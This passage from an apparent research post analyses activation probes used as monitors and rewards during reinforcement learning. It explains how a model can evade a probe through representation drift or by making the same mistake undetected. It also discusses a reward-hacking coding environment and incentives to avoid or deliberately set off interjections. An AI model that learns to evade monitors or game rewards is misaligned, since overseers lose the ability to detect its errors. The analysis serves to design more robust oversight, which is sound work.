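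These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, and from loopholes the researchers could identify. Larger models might learn subtler ways to avoid a monitor, but better training data might also make the probes harder to evade.

### Reading a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues also used probes as a reward but saw no evasion. Their probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its reward through representation drift, but the other kind of evasion was still possible.

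A model could still learn to write corrections that the frozen copy wrongly rates as good. This does not seem to have happened, because the share of errors that Gemini judged fixed or retracted rose during training. The reward probes also selected equally good interjections when the researchers ran the probes on the trained model's own activations, which suggests that training had not changed those activations much in ways that affect the probes' selections.

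The frozen copy may not be the only reason for the different results. In the biography environment, the reward gave double weight to detail, so the probe had to counteract an incentive to invent facts. Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections, had no competing reward for false ones, and screened out unreadable or vague interjections. They think evasion was harder to learn than the intended behaviour, and that more training could change this. Testing both designs on the same task would show how much the frozen copy contributes.

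In their system, the probes that decided when to interrupt also selected the claims for training, but the reward did not depend directly on the probes' scores. The probes remained precise on the trained model's answers but still missed many false claims.

### When an interjection costs the model reward

An interjection system can create training pressure on its own trigger even if alarms aren't penalized. If the system runs during reinforcement learning, any change it makes to the final reward also changes what the model learns. The reasoning below extends the results above to interjections, which those experiments did not test directly.

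Let p be the share of flagged runs that would otherwise fail, and let s and k be the rescue and break rates, as in the break-even rule. If success is worth V and each interjection has a direct cost c, such as a penalty for extra length, an alarm changes the expected reward by

V·(p·s − (1 − p)·k) − c.

If the result is negative, training favours runs that avoid the trigger. Suppose V is 1, s is 0.3, k is 0.1 and c is 0.02. If half of the flagged runs would fail, each alarm adds 0.08 to the expected reward. If training improves the model until only a fifth would fail, each alarm subtracts 0.04. So the same system could help at first and later push the model to avoid the trigger, just because fewer of its alarms are right.

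A model can avoid the trigger by no longer making the mistake, which is what the developers want, or by making the same mistake without setting off the probe. The reward alone does not distinguish between the two.

The pressure to evade the probe is strongest when the reward is flawed. In the programming environment, an undetected hack earned a reward of 3.5, and an honest attempt earned an average of 1.55. An interjection that got the model to make an honest attempt instead would therefore reduce its reward by an average of 1.95, even without an explicit penalty. The more effective the interjection, the more the model could gain by keeping the probe from triggering. Repairing the loophole would remove this incentive.

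Models may also learn to trigger interjections that help them. If interjections contain retrieved facts or a stronger model's solution, a run that sets off the probe may receive a higher reward than one that doesn't, especially on problems the model would otherwise fail. Training could then reinforce the uncertainty or error that set off the probe. A small penalty for each interjection would reduce this incentive, but too large a penalty would encourage the model to evade the probe.

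Developers can avoid both pressures by leaving interjections out of reinforcement learning and using them only after training. They can still run the probe without triggering interjections, and compare its scores on a fixed set of texts before and after training. Wong and colleagues found that drift was concentrated around the layer they monitored, so probes at more distant layers could serve as a further check, as long as those probes never affected the reward.

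But a model that has never seen interjections in training may handle them badly, for example by replying to whoever inserted the text. Developers who want to train with interjections could switch them off in a random half of the runs. The model would then practice with and without them, and the developers could check for dependence during training instead of discovering it when the system fails.
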